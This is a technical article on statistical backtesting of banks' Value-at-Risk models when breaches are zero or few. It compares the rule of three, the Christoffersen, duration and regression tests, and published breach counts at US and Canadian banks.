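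Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when one author's newborn daughter tested positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders. The test had previously given about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. Setting the false-positive rate at the rule-of-three bound gives about a 2% chance that the child had the disorder, while setting it at the observed rate of zero makes the disorder certain. The bound is meant to be cautious, but using it here gives too low an estimate of the danger to the child. Winkler and colleagues recommend a Bayesian estimate, which also draws on what experts knew before the test.

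*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also criticises the rule of three because its pessimism compounds when someone combines several probabilities. Suppose two trading desks with independent results each go 250 days without a breach. The 95% upper bound on each desk's breach rate is 1.19%, and adding the two bounds gives 2.38% for the total of the two rates. But if both rates really were 1.19%, the chance that neither desk would have a breach is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. A 95% bound on the total is only 1.19%, the same as for one desk.

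### An empty record compared with an ordinary pass

Discussions of backtesting usually stress how often an understated VaR passes. Kupiec, for example, puts the chance of detecting a true breach rate of 3% at 65% with one year of data and roughly 90% with two. Campbell links the 65% to a threshold of eight breaches, but it matches a threshold of seven in 255 days. With eight, the chance of detection would be 50%. Lopez warns that tests with such low power will often classify inaccurate models as "acceptably accurate". Berkowitz, then at the Federal Reserve, considered none of the available methods for evaluating such forecasts suitable for banks' typical sample sizes.

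These figures describe the test before anyone knows the result, and they don't distinguish between passes with different numbers of breaches. A bank that passes with six breaches gives its supervisor much less reassurance than one that passes with none. We can see the difference by comparing how likely each result is under a correct model and under a wrong one.

| True breach rate | Chance of 0 to 4 breaches in 250 days | Chance of no breaches |
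|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | 89.2% | 8.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 0.64% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 0.05% |

If a supervisor knows only that the bank is in the green zone, that result is twice as likely with a correct model as with a breach rate of 2%, and seven times as likely as with 3%. Knowing that there were no breaches raises these ratios to about 13 and 164. For a 99% VaR, a record without breaches is therefore strong evidence against a constant breach rate of 2% or 3%, and the coverage test's low power is a poor reason to dismiss it.

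A year without breaches is weak evidence that a 99.9% VaR model is correct. The probability of such a year is 77.9% if the model is correct and 60.6% if breaches occur at twice the forecast rate, so it is only 1.3 times as likely with the correct model.

### Clustered breaches

The rule of three assumes that days are independent, as Eypasch and colleagues state for their patients. But breaches often cluster, which makes empty records more common. If breaches always come in pairs, as in the earlier case, and their average rate is 1%, a new pair starts on only about one day in 200. The chance of an empty year is then about 28%, compared with 8.1% with independent breaches.

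When breaches cluster, the rule of three in effect bounds the rate at which clusters start, and that bound must be multiplied by the average cluster size to bound the breach rate. After 250 days without a breach, the upper bound is about 2.4% if breaches come in pairs and about 6% if they come in clusters of five, which is no longer reassuring for a 99% VaR. An empty record contains no clusters from which to estimate their size, so the analyst must get that figure elsewhere, such as from the bank's earlier history or the records of similar banks.

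### A calm year and a crisis

The rule of three also assumes a constant breach rate, but if the days are independent, its bound still holds for the average rate over the period that the record covers. This is because a rate that varies from day to day makes an empty record slightly less likely than a constant rate with the same average. For example, if the rate is 0.1% in the first half of the year and 1.9% in the second, the average is 1% and the chance of an empty year is 8.0%, almost the same as with a constant rate of 1%. The bound may not hold for the next year, because the average rate could change.

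Suppose a bank keeps its VaR at 10 million in all markets, and one year in twelve is a crisis year. Losses exceed the VaR on 0.2% of days in calm years and on 10% of days in crisis years. If results are normally distributed, this happens when daily results are about two and a quarter times as volatile in a crisis as in calm markets.

| | Calm year | Crisis year | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
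| Breach rate | 0.2% | 10% | 1.02% |
| Expected breaches in 250 days | 0.5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Chance of no breaches | 60.6% | practically zero | 55.6% |

The VaR is too high in every calm year and far too low in every crisis, yet its long-run breach rate is almost exactly the intended 1%. Lopez warns that changing volatility can cause a coverage test to miss such errors.

After a calm year without a breach, the rule of three gives the bank an upper bound of 1.19% on the breach rate. That bound is correct for that year, when the true rate was 0.2%, but the rate in a crisis is more than eight times the bound. More calm data widens the gap. After four calm years without a breach, the bound is 0.3%, and the crisis rate is 33 times as high.

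The empty year is even weak evidence for this bank's defective VaR over a correct one. A VaR that is correct every day has an 8.1% chance of a year without breaches, while this bank's has a 55.6% chance, almost seven times as high. But an empty year is 164 times as likely under the correct model as under one with a constant breach rate of 3%. How much an empty record proves therefore depends on which errors the supervisor is checking for.

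Several banks saw such a change in 2007, when losses on American mortgages spread through financial markets. *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, a report in the trade publication Risk, lists their breaches for the third quarter. Bear Stearns had ten breaches of its 95% VaR, after only one before the crisis. Goldman Sachs had five, after one in the first half of the year. Goldman's five were not remarkable, since a correct 95% VaR has about a 21% chance of at least five breaches in a quarter. Its single breach in the first half was more unusual, because a correct model should average about six over roughly 125 days and has only a 1.2% chance of one or none.

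The most extreme case was UBS, which had 16 breaches of its 99% VaR in the third quarter of 2007, its first breaches since 1998. The years from 1999 to 2006 contain about 2,000 trading days, and the chance of a correct model recording no breaches over that many days is about two in a billion. UBS's VaR had clearly been overstated in those years, and an exact test that started in January 1999 would have rejected it by the spring of 2000. At the end of 2006, the rule of three would have put the breach rate at no more than 0.15%, but in the third quarter of 2007 losses exceeded the VaR on about one trading day in four. UBS reported another 50 breaches for 2008, and explained that its model used five years of data and so reacted slowly to a rise in volatility.

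The 2,000 days were enough to estimate the breach rate precisely for the markets of 1999 to 2006. But UBS had only eight yearly observations for judging how likely a crisis was. Even if the years were independent, eight without a crisis would give a 95% upper bound of 31% on the chance of a crisis in any one year.

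## What can Christoffersen's independence test detect with zero, one or two breaches?

Christoffersen's independence test detects only breaches on consecutive days, so it needs at least two breaches to find anything. With none, part of the calculation is undefined. With one, the model passes almost perfectly whether or not its breaches tend to cluster. With two, the model fails if they fall on consecutive days and passes easily otherwise. The test therefore can't help a supervisor judge a year with no breaches, which is when it is most needed, because such a year is much less reassuring if breaches tend to cluster.

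### The two-state Markov model

Christoffersen designed the test for forecasts of variables whose volatility changes, and demonstrated it on exchange rates. The test models breaches as a first-order Markov chain, in which the probability of a breach can depend on whether there was one the previous day. Its two parameters are $\pi_{01}$, the probability of a breach after a day without one, and $\pi_{11}$, the probability of a breach after a day with one. These are equal if breaches are independent, and $\pi_{11}$ is larger if breaches cluster.

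We estimate both from pairs of consecutive days. Let $T_{ij}$ be the number of days in state $j$ that follow a day in state $i$, where 1 means a breach. The five-day record (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) has four pairs, with $T_{00}=2$, $T_{01}=1$, $T_{10}=1$ and $T_{11}=0$. A record of 250 days has 249 pairs, because the first day has no predecessor. The estimates are

$$\hat\pi_{01} = \frac{T_{01}}{T_{00}+T_{01}}, \qquad \hat\pi_{11} = \frac{T_{11}}{T_{10}+T_{11}},$$

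and the likelihood of the record is

$$L(\pi_{01},\pi_{11}) = (1-\pi_{01})^{T_{00}}\,\pi_{01}^{T_{01}}\,(1-\pi_{11})^{T_{10}}\,\pi_{11}^{T_{11}}.$$

The independence statistic compares this model with one that has a single breach rate $\hat\pi$, the share of breaches among the 249 days:

$$LR_{ind} = 2\ln\frac{L(\hat\pi_{01},\hat\pi_{11})}{L(\hat\pi,\hat\pi)}.$$

The test rejects independence at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 3.84. The formula does not include the promised breach rate $p$, so a model can pass with far too many breaches or far too few.

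Christoffersen's joint test, the conditional coverage test, brings $p$ back in. Its null hypothesis is that both probabilities equal $p$, and its statistic is the sum of two parts:

$$LR_{cc} = 2\ln\frac{L(\hat\pi_{01},\hat\pi_{11})}{L(p,p)} = LR_{uc} + LR_{ind}.$$

Here $LR_{uc}$ is Kupiec's coverage statistic, computed without the first day. The null hypothesis fixes two parameters, so the 5% critical value rises to 5.99.

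### Zero, one and two breaches

The following results are for a 99% VaR and 250 days, with no breach on the first or last day.

| Record | $T_{00}$ | $T_{01}$ | $T_{10}$ | $T_{11}$ | $\hat\pi_{11}$ | $LR_{ind}$ | $LR_{uc}$ | $LR_{cc}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No breaches | 249 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/0 | undefined | 5.01 | undefined |
| One breach | 247 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
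| Two separate breaches | 245 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Two adjacent breaches | 246 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | **7.49** | 0.10 | **7.60** |

With no breaches, no day follows a breach, so the estimate of $\pi_{11}$ is zero divided by zero. Kupiec's test also has an undefined term, zero times the logarithm of zero, but that term has a limit of zero. A record with no breaches is equally likely whether $\pi_{11}$ is 1% or 90%, so it can't be used to estimate $\pi_{11}$, however the formula is written. The same problem occurs if the only breach is on the last day, because the record ends before the next day's result.

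A program can still produce a number by setting the independence part to zero, since a model with clustering fits a record with no breaches no better than a model without clustering. The joint statistic is then Kupiec's 5.01, and the model passes at the 5% level because the critical value for a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom is 5.99. Under that distribution, the probability of exceeding $s$ is $e^{-s/2}$, so the p-value is exactly $0.99^{249}$, or 8.2%, which is the true probability of 249 days without a breach. The joint test is therefore more accurate here than Kupiec's own test, but this is a coincidence, and the result concerns only coverage.

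One breach gives a statistic of 0.01 and a p-value of 93%. This is weak evidence of independence because it rests on a single observation, the day after the breach. Even if half of all breaches were followed by another the next day, the test would give the same result half the time. The exact 95% upper bound on $\pi_{11}$, the probability that a breach follows a breach, is 95% after one isolated breach and 78% after two. To bring it below 10%, a bank would need 29 isolated breaches, which a correct 99% VaR would take more than eleven years to produce.

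With two breaches, the result depends only on whether they are adjacent. If they fall on a Monday and Tuesday, the statistic is 7.49 and the test rejects at the 1% level. Moving the second breach to Wednesday reduces the statistic to 0.03, the same as if the breaches were six months apart. The rejection has some justification, because two independent breaches in 250 days have only a 0.8% chance of being adjacent. But it depends on a single adjacent pair, and the 50% estimate of $\pi_{11}$ comes from two observations.

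The test also rejects independence when a year has three or four breaches with a single adjacent pair (statistics of 5.43 and 4.11), but not when it has five (3.15). Without an adjacent pair, even ten breaches give a statistic of only 0.84. The probabilities of the records that lead to rejection add up to about 1.4%, which is the test's actual size at a nominal 5%.

In *Testing for a serial correlation in VaR failures*, Małecka (2021) simulated the same test and found a size of 2.3%. The difference of about one percentage point probably comes from the first day. If a program includes that day in the single-rate likelihood but leaves it out of the Markov likelihood, a breach that day raises the statistic to about 13 and causes a false rejection. A correct model has a 1% chance of a breach that day. The same adjustment also accounts for Małecka's results at nominal sizes of 1% and 10%.

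Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, give a rule for records without consecutive breaches, where $T_{11}=0$ and the formula again contains zero times the logarithm of zero. They drop the two factors that involve $\pi_{11}$ and use

$$L = (1-\pi_{01})^{T_{00}}\,\pi_{01}^{T_{01}}.$$

The rule is correct for the same reason as the limit in Kupiec's test, and it produces the values of 0.01 and 0.03 in the table. It makes the statistic computable but adds no information about clustering.

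### Breaches that are close but not adjacent

A model that reacts slowly to rising volatility may have two breaches in a week without having them on consecutive days. *Backtesting Value-at-Risk* (Pajhede, 2015) therefore extends the Markov test to cover the previous $k$ days. Its two parameters are the probability of a breach when at least one occurred in those $k$ days and the probability when none did. With $k=1$, this is Christoffersen's test. Pajhede suggests setting $k$ to 5, 10 or 20.

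Suppose two breaches in the middle of the year are three days apart. Christoffersen's independence statistic is 0.03, but Pajhede's, with a window of $k=5$ days, is 4.26, which is enough to reject. A longer window can weaken the test. With $k=10$, even two adjacent breaches give only 3.57, which is too low to reject, because the window then covers eleven days with one breach among them, instead of six. The estimate of the new parameter is again 0/0 with no breaches and zero with one, so the test still needs at least two breaches.

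Pajhede tested the method on simulated returns with changing volatility and a VaR estimated by historical simulation, which uses the sorted returns of recent days. With 1,000 days of data, a ten-day window roughly doubled the joint test's rejection rate. With 500 days, the shortest record in the study, the original joint test rejected a correct 99% VaR only 1.1% of the time at a nominal 5% significance level, and the ten-day version rejected it 2.7% of the time.

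The first-order test can miss breaches that cluster a few days apart, as happened at one real trading desk. Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier (2007), in *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data*, obtained daily results and 99% VaR forecasts for four desks at a large international bank. One desk had four breaches in 623 days. Its joint Markov statistic was 0.98, so it passed easily. The Ljung–Box test, which adds up the squared correlations between each day's breach indicator and those of earlier days, gave 0.03 with a one-day lag and 38.6 with lags of up to five days. These values imply that one pair of breaches was between two and five days apart.

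Berkowitz and colleagues report a p-value of 0.9% for the five-day version, which overstates the evidence of clustering. If four breaches fall at random in 623 days, at least two will be within five days of each other about 9% of the time. The reported p-value is much lower because it comes from simulated records with any number of breaches. Most of these records have more than four, so one close pair raises the statistic less.

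### Tests based on the gaps between breaches

Christoffersen and Pelletier proposed replacing the daily record with the number of days between breaches. If a 99% VaR is correct, these gaps average 100 days, and the chance of a breach tomorrow does not depend on how long ago the last one occurred. Clustering produces too many short gaps in turbulent markets and too many long gaps in calm markets.

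Their main test fits a Weibull distribution, which engineers often use for the lifetimes of components. Under this distribution, the breach rate $D$ days after the last breach is

$$\lambda(D) = a^b\, b\, D^{b-1}.$$

If $b=1$, the rate is constant. If $b$ is below one, the rate is high just after a breach and then falls, as it would if breaches clustered. The independence test is a likelihood-ratio test of $b=1$, and a joint version also tests whether $a=p$.

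A second test uses the order of the gaps. In the exponential autoregressive conditional duration (EACD) model, the expected length of a gap is $\omega + \alpha D_{i-1}$, where $D_{i-1}$ is the previous gap. Independence means $\alpha=0$, while a positive $\alpha$ means short gaps tend to follow short gaps.

Two breaches give only one complete gap. The test treats the incomplete gaps at the start and end of the record as censored, like an unfinished wait in Kupiec's test of the time until the first breach.

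One breach leaves two incomplete gaps and no complete one. The likelihood is then highest when the breach rate is zero, whatever the value of $b$, so the test cannot estimate whether the rate rises or falls after a breach. The same problem arises in a record with no breaches, which has a single gap that is incomplete at both ends. Małecka likewise requires at least two breaches for the EACD test, because estimating its parameters requires three gaps.

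Even two breaches may not be enough for the Weibull test. If the one complete gap is longer than both incomplete gaps, the likelihood grows without limit as the fitted distribution narrows around the complete gap's length. Christoffersen and Pelletier discarded such records, which made up fewer than 3% of their simulations for a 99% VaR and 500 days.

Their results favour the Weibull test in longer records. They simulated share-like returns with changing volatility and estimated a 99% VaR from the previous 500 days of returns. With 1,000 days of forecasts and a 5% test, the Weibull test rejected 59.0% of the time and the Markov test 33.2%. With 500 days, the rates were much closer, at 35.2% and 33.2%. The journal version, *Backtesting Value-at-Risk* (2004), describes the duration tests as considerably more powerful than earlier tests in realistic situations. The simulations don't cover a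 single year of data, for which many records have no complete gap between breaches.

Later work has tried to improve on the Weibull approach. In *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, Candelon, Colletaz and colleagues (2011) compare the gaps between breaches directly with the geometric distribution, which the gaps follow if the model is correct. Berkowitz and colleagues use a geometric test in which the breach rate varies as a power of the number of days since the last breach. Their test counts time in whole days instead of treating it as continuous, as the Weibull distribution does.

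### The regression test

Engle and Manganelli's dynamic quantile test checks whether anything known the day before helps to predict a breach. In a simple version, with $I_t$ equal to 1 on a breach day and 0 otherwise, the regression is

$$I_t - p = \delta + \beta\,(I_{t-1}-p) + \gamma\,\mathrm{VaR}_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

If the model is correct, $\delta$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are all zero. A nonzero $\beta$ means that yesterday's breach helps to predict today's, and a nonzero $\gamma$ means that the probability of a breach varies with the level of VaR. The test can also include other variables, such as past returns.

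When a 99% VaR record has no breaches, the left-hand side of the regression is −0.01 every day. The lagged breach term is also −0.01 every day, so its effect cannot be separated from that of the constant $\delta$. The usual formulas for the coefficients then require division by zero, so Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Pham (2012), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, treat the test as impossible to compute without a breach.

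Some regression software handles such overlaps automatically. The statistic is then $Tp/(1-p)$, or 2.53 for 250 days, the same as the score statistic for coverage. The VaR forecasts don't affect this result, however much they varied during the year, because the outcome never changed.

Berkowitz and colleagues replace the linear regression with a logit model, which keeps the predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. This does not help when the record contains no breaches, because the fit keeps improving as the constant falls towards minus infinity and the predicted probability falls towards zero.

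Dumitrescu and colleagues developed a family of similar models in which today's breach probability also depends on yesterday's predicted probability. They could compute the simplest version for every simulated record, including those with no breaches. For a record with no breaches, the model fits best when it predicts a breach probability close to zero every day, so its likelihood-ratio statistic can't exceed 5.03, the value from Kupiec's test. This statistic also measures coverage and provides no evidence about clustering.

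Once there is one breach, the regression test has an advantage over the Markov test. The Markov test's only evidence about clustering comes from the following day, but the regression also uses the VaR forecast on the day of the breach. If that forecast was unusually low for the year, the breach is some evidence that the model set VaR too low in calm markets.

### How often the tests can be computed

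The feasibility ratio is the share of simulated records for which a test returns a result. Berkowitz and colleagues generated 10,000 records from a correct 99% VaR model at each of several lengths, and reported these ratios:

| Test | 250 days | 500 days | 750 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov (joint) | 91.9% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Regression | 91.9% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Geometric duration | 71.2% | 96.6% | 99.6% |
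| Weibull duration | 69.0% | 96.2% | 99.5% |

The one-year figures reflect the binomial probabilities that a correct 99% VaR model has at least one breach in a year (91.9%) or at least two (71.4%). The Weibull ratio is slightly below 71.4% because the test also can't be computed for some records with two breaches. For a 95% VaR, every test could be computed in all the simulated one-year records, because a correct model averages 12.5 breaches a year.

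A computable result may still be unreliable. With 250 days of data and a nominal size of 10%, the joint Markov test rejected 5.0% of correct models and the geometric test rejected 53.1%. The Markov figure excludes records with no breaches. Those records have a limiting test statistic of 5.01, which exceeds the 10% critical value of 4.61, so including them would add about eight percentage points and raise the test's actual size to roughly 13%.

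### Published power leaves out the empty years

To measure power, Berkowitz and colleagues fitted a model of changing volatility to each of the four desks' results and simulated returns from it. They then calculated a 99% VaR from the previous 250 days of simulated returns, a method that reacts too slowly when volatility changes. They set the cut-offs by simulation so that each test had a true size of 10%.

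Their published power figures cover only the records for which a test could be computed, as they acknowledge. A supervisor who gets no result from a test cannot reject the model, so the share of all records that lead to rejection is more useful. Małecka calls this share effective power and calculates it by multiplying the published power by the feasibility ratio. The table shows both figures for the four desks with 250 days of data, with the published power first in each cell and the effective power second.

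| Simulated desk | Markov (joint) | Weibull | Geometric | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk 1 | 18.6% → 16.8% | 14.3% → 10.0% | 32.6% → 27.1% | 42.0% → 37.8% |
| Desk 2 | 21.1% → 18.2% | 13.7% → 9.2% | 36.5% → 29.8% | 45.1% → 38.9% |
| Desk 3 | 7.3% → 6.8% | 7.9% → 5.6% | 13.7% → 11.6% | 33.3% → 31.2% |
| Desk 4 | 23.4% → 20.2% | 15.9% → 10.8% | 40.6% → 33.1% | 47.1% → 40.7% |
| Correct model | 10% → 9.2% | 10% → 6.9% | 10% → 7.1% | 10% → 9.2% |

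The Weibull test loses about 30% of its published power, and the Markov test between 6% and 14%. Counting missing results as passes also lowers the rate of false rejections, so a fair comparison needs the last row. On desk 3, the Markov and Weibull tests reject the wrong model less often than they would reject a correct one. The regression test is the best of the four on every desk, but it misses the faulty VaR at least about 60% of the time.

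The published power omits years without breaches, which are also not a random sample. On desks 2 and 4, the faulty VaR produced such a year in about 13% of simulations, compared with 8.1% for a correct model. The faulty VaR reacts slowly to volatility, so its breaches cluster in some years and leave others with none.

Christoffersen and Pelletier applied a stricter rule in their own study. They discarded every record with fewer than two breaches so that every test used the same records. They argue that this is realistic because a bank's risk managers would probably not start backtesting before a couple of breaches had occurred. That may be true of an internal study, but supervisors count breaches every quarter, even when there are none. The rule would discard 28.6% of one-year records from a correct 99% VaR.

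They also acknowledge that the rule raises measured power, most of all in short records. This explains why the Markov test's power fell from 33.2% with 500 days to 29.4% with 750, although more data should make an error easier to find. At 500 days, the test also appeared more powerful for a 99% VaR (33.2%) than for a 95% VaR (30.1%), even though a 95% VaR has about five times as many breaches.

Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier (2009) added Kupiec's test to their revised paper and could compute it for every record. With 250 days, the test's power on the four desks was 12.9%, 20.7%, 6.9% and 21.3%. After the adjustment for missing results, the joint Markov test therefore has more power than Kupiec's simple count of breaches only on desk 1.

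However, most of the rejections by Kupiec's test come from years with no breaches. The test's reported size shows that the simulations counted such years as rejections, and these years made up 9.2% of the records on desk 1 and 13.4% on desk 4. In those years, Kupiec's test rejects a faulty model for having too few breaches, although the model's fault is that its VaR responds too slowly to volatility. A bank that lowered its VaR in response would make the next cluster of breaches worse.

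### A desk with one breach in 623 days

Another of the four real desks had one breach in 623 days, when a correct 99% VaR would have about six on average. The Weibull and geometric tests returned NaN. The joint Markov test rejected the model, with a statistic of 6.849 and a p-value of 1.8%.

Although Christoffersen's joint test is the standard way to look for clustering, it rejected this desk's model because there were too few breaches. In the revised paper, Kupiec's statistic, which tests the number of breaches, accounts for 6.846 of the joint statistic, and the independence part adds only 0.003. A correct model has only a 1.4% chance of at most one breach in 623 days, so the desk's VaR was probably too high. One breach cannot form a cluster, so the desk's record is almost no guide to whether future breaches would cluster.

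## Why do real models go a year or more without a breach?

Real VaR models go a year or more without a breach mainly because either the VaR is too high for a calm market or the profit figure in the backtest includes income that the VaR leaves out. Neither protects a bank in a crisis, and banks have recorded years with almost no breaches followed by a cluster of them.

### Breach counts at real banks

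*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) gave the first direct evidence on banks' own forecasts, using daily results and 99% VaR forecasts from six large US banks, mostly for January 1998 to March 2000. *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Perignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) covered the six largest Canadian banks from 1999 to 2005, using figures extracted from the banks' annual reports. *Evaluating Value at Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks* (Chen and Zheng, 2010) did the same for five large Canadian banks during the financial crisis.

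| Sample | Days | Expected breaches | Observed breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six US banks, August to October 1998 (Berkowitz and O’Brien) | 385 | 4 | 14 |
| The same banks, all other months | 3,255 | 33 | 2 |
| Six Canadian banks, 1999–2005 (Perignon and colleagues) | 7,354 | 74 | 2 |
| Five Canadian banks, financial crisis (Chen and Zheng) | 4,340 | 43 | 47 |

The 14 US breaches came in the months when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large hedge fund nearly collapsed. One of the six US banks had no breaches in 573 days, which would happen with a correct model only 0.3% of the time. Wang and Deng (2006) reported no breaches at four of the six Canadian banks in *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks?*, a student project that preceded the 2008 article.

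O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, found a similar reversal at large US banks. Before June 2007, four banks had breaches on 0% to 0.4% of days. During the crisis, those four and one other bank had breaches on 2.7% to 10% of days. At four of the five banks, the breach rate over both periods combined was not significantly different from 1%, so their models would have passed a coverage test on the full record.

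Breaches became rare again after the financial crisis. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) collected quarterly breach counts from large US, European and Canadian banks for *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*. A correct 99% VaR model would average 0.63 breaches a quarter. These banks averaged 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013.

More recent counts cover all the US banks that use their own models for trading risk. There were 34 such banks at the end of 2024, so correct models would produce about 21 breaches a quarter. The figures below come from two articles in the trade publication Risk, *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* and *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic*.

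| Period | Breaches per quarter, all US banks |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2020 | 207 |
| Second quarter of 2020 to third quarter of 2021 | 7 at most |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 to first quarter of 2023 | 10 to 30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 15 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 34 |

Regulators largely disregarded the 207 breaches because of the pandemic. The 34 in 2025 followed the announcement of new US tariffs. Correct models would have had more than the 15 breaches recorded in late 2024, which *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* treats as a sign of strained models. Banks and journalists have become so used to seeing few breaches that an ordinary number looks like a problem to them.

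### Fees and intraday gains in reported profit

A VaR forecast covers the positions a bank held at the end of the previous day. Reported trading profit often also includes fees, commissions, interest and gains from trading during the day. Clean profit and loss includes only what the previous day's positions would have gained or lost.

Suppose a bank's 10 million VaR is correct for its clean results, which follow a normal distribution, and the bank earns 2 million in fees every day. Its positions must then lose more than 12 million to cause a breach, so the breach rate falls from 1% to 0.26% and the chance of a year without breaches rises from 8% to 52%.

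Income of this kind may explain most of the missing breaches at US banks before 2007. The table uses averages from O'Brien and Szerszen, who rescaled each bank's figures to hide its identity. The "1% loss" is the loss that the bank's reported losses exceeded on 1% of days. The last column adds the bank's average daily profit to that loss to roughly remove fees.

| Bank | Average daily profit | 1% loss | Average VaR | VaR ÷ 1% loss | The same ratio without average profit |
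|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.46 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.27 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 3.5 | 1.3 |

Compared with reported results, the VaR looks about two to three times too high, but it is only 10% to 30% too high once the average profit is subtracted from those results. This adjustment is crude because average profit also includes gains on the positions themselves. Berkowitz and O'Brien made the same adjustment for their six banks and got an average breach rate close to 1%. But it hardly changed the rates of the three banks with the most excessive VaRs, so those banks must have had another problem.

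Fee income also reduces the number of losing days. Positions alone should lose money on roughly half of all days. Bank of Montreal lost money on only 28 of 1,268 days in Wang and Deng's data, so it had few chances to breach any VaR. National Bank of Canada lost money on 40% of days and still had no more than one breach, which is harder to explain by fees.

Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010), in *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, examined the annual reports of the world's 200 largest commercial banks for 2005 to 2008. Fewer than 6% of the banks said they backtested with clean results. Those banks averaged 122 losing days and 6.12 breaches a year, compared with 65 losing days and 2.14 breaches at banks that included both fees and intraday gains. Banks that use clean results tend to be larger, so part of the gap may have other causes. With controls for size,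 trading activity, country and year, the estimates imply that banks using clean results had about 70% more breaches than the rest.

Intraday trading can also add breaches, because it makes results more volatile. The Spanish bank La Caixa published breach counts for both clean and reported results. In 2007 it had eight breaches with clean results and three with reported ones, but in 2008 it had five and nine.

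Basel rules that took effect in 2013 require banks to exclude fees and similar income from the backtest. Fees are therefore unlikely to explain the breach-free US records of 2020 and 2021.

### Adding up the VaRs of separate desks

Some banks calculate VaR separately for each group of positions and add the results, which assumes that every group has its worst day at the same time. If two desks have independent, normally distributed results and a correct VaR of 6 million each, the correct VaR for both together is 8.5 million, but addition gives 12 million. Combined losses then exceed the VaR on only 0.05% of days, and 88% of years have no breaches. Normal breach counts at the desks but too few for the bank as a whole are therefore a sign of this problem.

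US regulations required banks that built their total VaR from separate parts to simply add the parts together. Berkowitz and O'Brien report that several of the banks with the most excessive VaRs relied heavily on this method.

Later evidence differs by country. Lin and Qin, in *Do banks underestimate VaR diversification?*, found that Canadian banks tended to allow for less diversification between types of risk than historical correlations justified, but found no such tendency at US banks. Perignon and Smith (2010), in *Diversification and Value-at-Risk*, also found that US banks allowed for about as much diversification as the data supported, and often more. They conclude that the VaRs for individual types of risk must be biased. Adding VaRs across desks is also unlikely to explain why the single desk had only one breach in 623 days.

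### Slow models in calm markets

A calm market leads to a record with no breaches only if the VaR doesn't fall along with volatility. It often doesn't fall under historical simulation, the most common method, because that method usually weights every day in its data equally.

Suppose a bank calculates VaR from the last 500 days, all of them turbulent, and volatility then halves. After a year of calm, half of the data still comes from the turbulent period, including nearly all the largest losses. If daily results are normally distributed, the VaR is still 77% too high, and the chance of any breach during that year is well under 1%.

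The same delay causes clusters of breaches when volatility rises. If the 500 days are all calm and volatility doubles, the breach rate jumps to 12%. It is still about 7% after 60 days, because only 60 of the 500 days come from the more volatile period. The bank should expect about six breaches in the first quarter, ten times the normal number.

Banks' VaRs did react this slowly. From August to October 1998, VaR at the five US banks with breaches ranged from 20% below to 30% above its level in the previous three months. Berkowitz and O'Brien also calculated VaR with a GARCH model, which updates its volatility estimate every day from recent results, and this VaR rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks. O'Brien and Szerszen found that in the 2008 crisis, movements lasting less than a quarter accounted for 80% to 98% of the variation in the size of daily results, but only 10% to 22% of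 the variation in VaR.

Slow models also fit the US counts since 2020. The quarter with 207 breaches added many extreme movements to the banks' data, and the total was seven or fewer in each of the next six quarters.

They do not explain the quiet years before 2007 nearly as well. O'Brien and Szerszen applied historical simulation with a two-year window to the banks' reported profits, which included fees. The resulting VaRs had breach rates of 0.7% to 2.0% before the crisis, so the slow method did not by itself suppress breaches. The rates rose to between 2.7% and 6.8% in the crisis.

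### When does deliberate caution pay?

A bank has little reason to overstate its VaR to avoid the higher capital multiplier that follows five or more breaches in a year. The table shows the average capital requirement under the 1996 multipliers, assuming independent, normally distributed results.

| Reported VaR, as a share of the correct VaR | Breach rate | Average multiplier | Average capital, as a multiple of the correct VaR |
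|---|---|---|---|
| 120% | 0.26% | 3.00 | 3.60 |
| 100% | 1.00% | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| 90% | 1.81% | 3.26 | 2.94 |
| 80% | 3.14% | 3.67 | 2.94 |
| 50% | 12.2% | 4.00 | 2.00 |

When VaR is correct, breaches raise the average capital multiplier only from 3.00 to 3.05. Avoiding all breaches therefore reduces required capital by at most 1.6%, while overstating VaR by 20% raises it by a net 18%. Understating VaR requires less capital than reporting it correctly, because the multiplier stops rising at four. Under the current rules, which base capital on expected shortfall, overstating VaR raises required capital only if the same model also overstates expected shortfall.

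Caution benefits a bank only if breaches harm it in other ways. A bank with five breaches faces closer supervision and the expense of responding to it. Wang and Deng add that investors and clients may see a breach as a sign of danger. These consequences matter most to a bank with plenty of spare capital, which can easily meet a higher capital requirement.

The penalty can still be large in money terms. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty* reports that the bank had to hold billions of dollars more against market risk after the turmoil of spring 2025. Penalties can also be rare. *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches* reports that three breaches in one quarter took Goldman Sachs's multiplier above three for the first time in more than a decade. Going that long without a penalty doesn't prove that a model is cautious, because a correct model has about a 32% chance of staying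 below five breaches in each of ten separate years.

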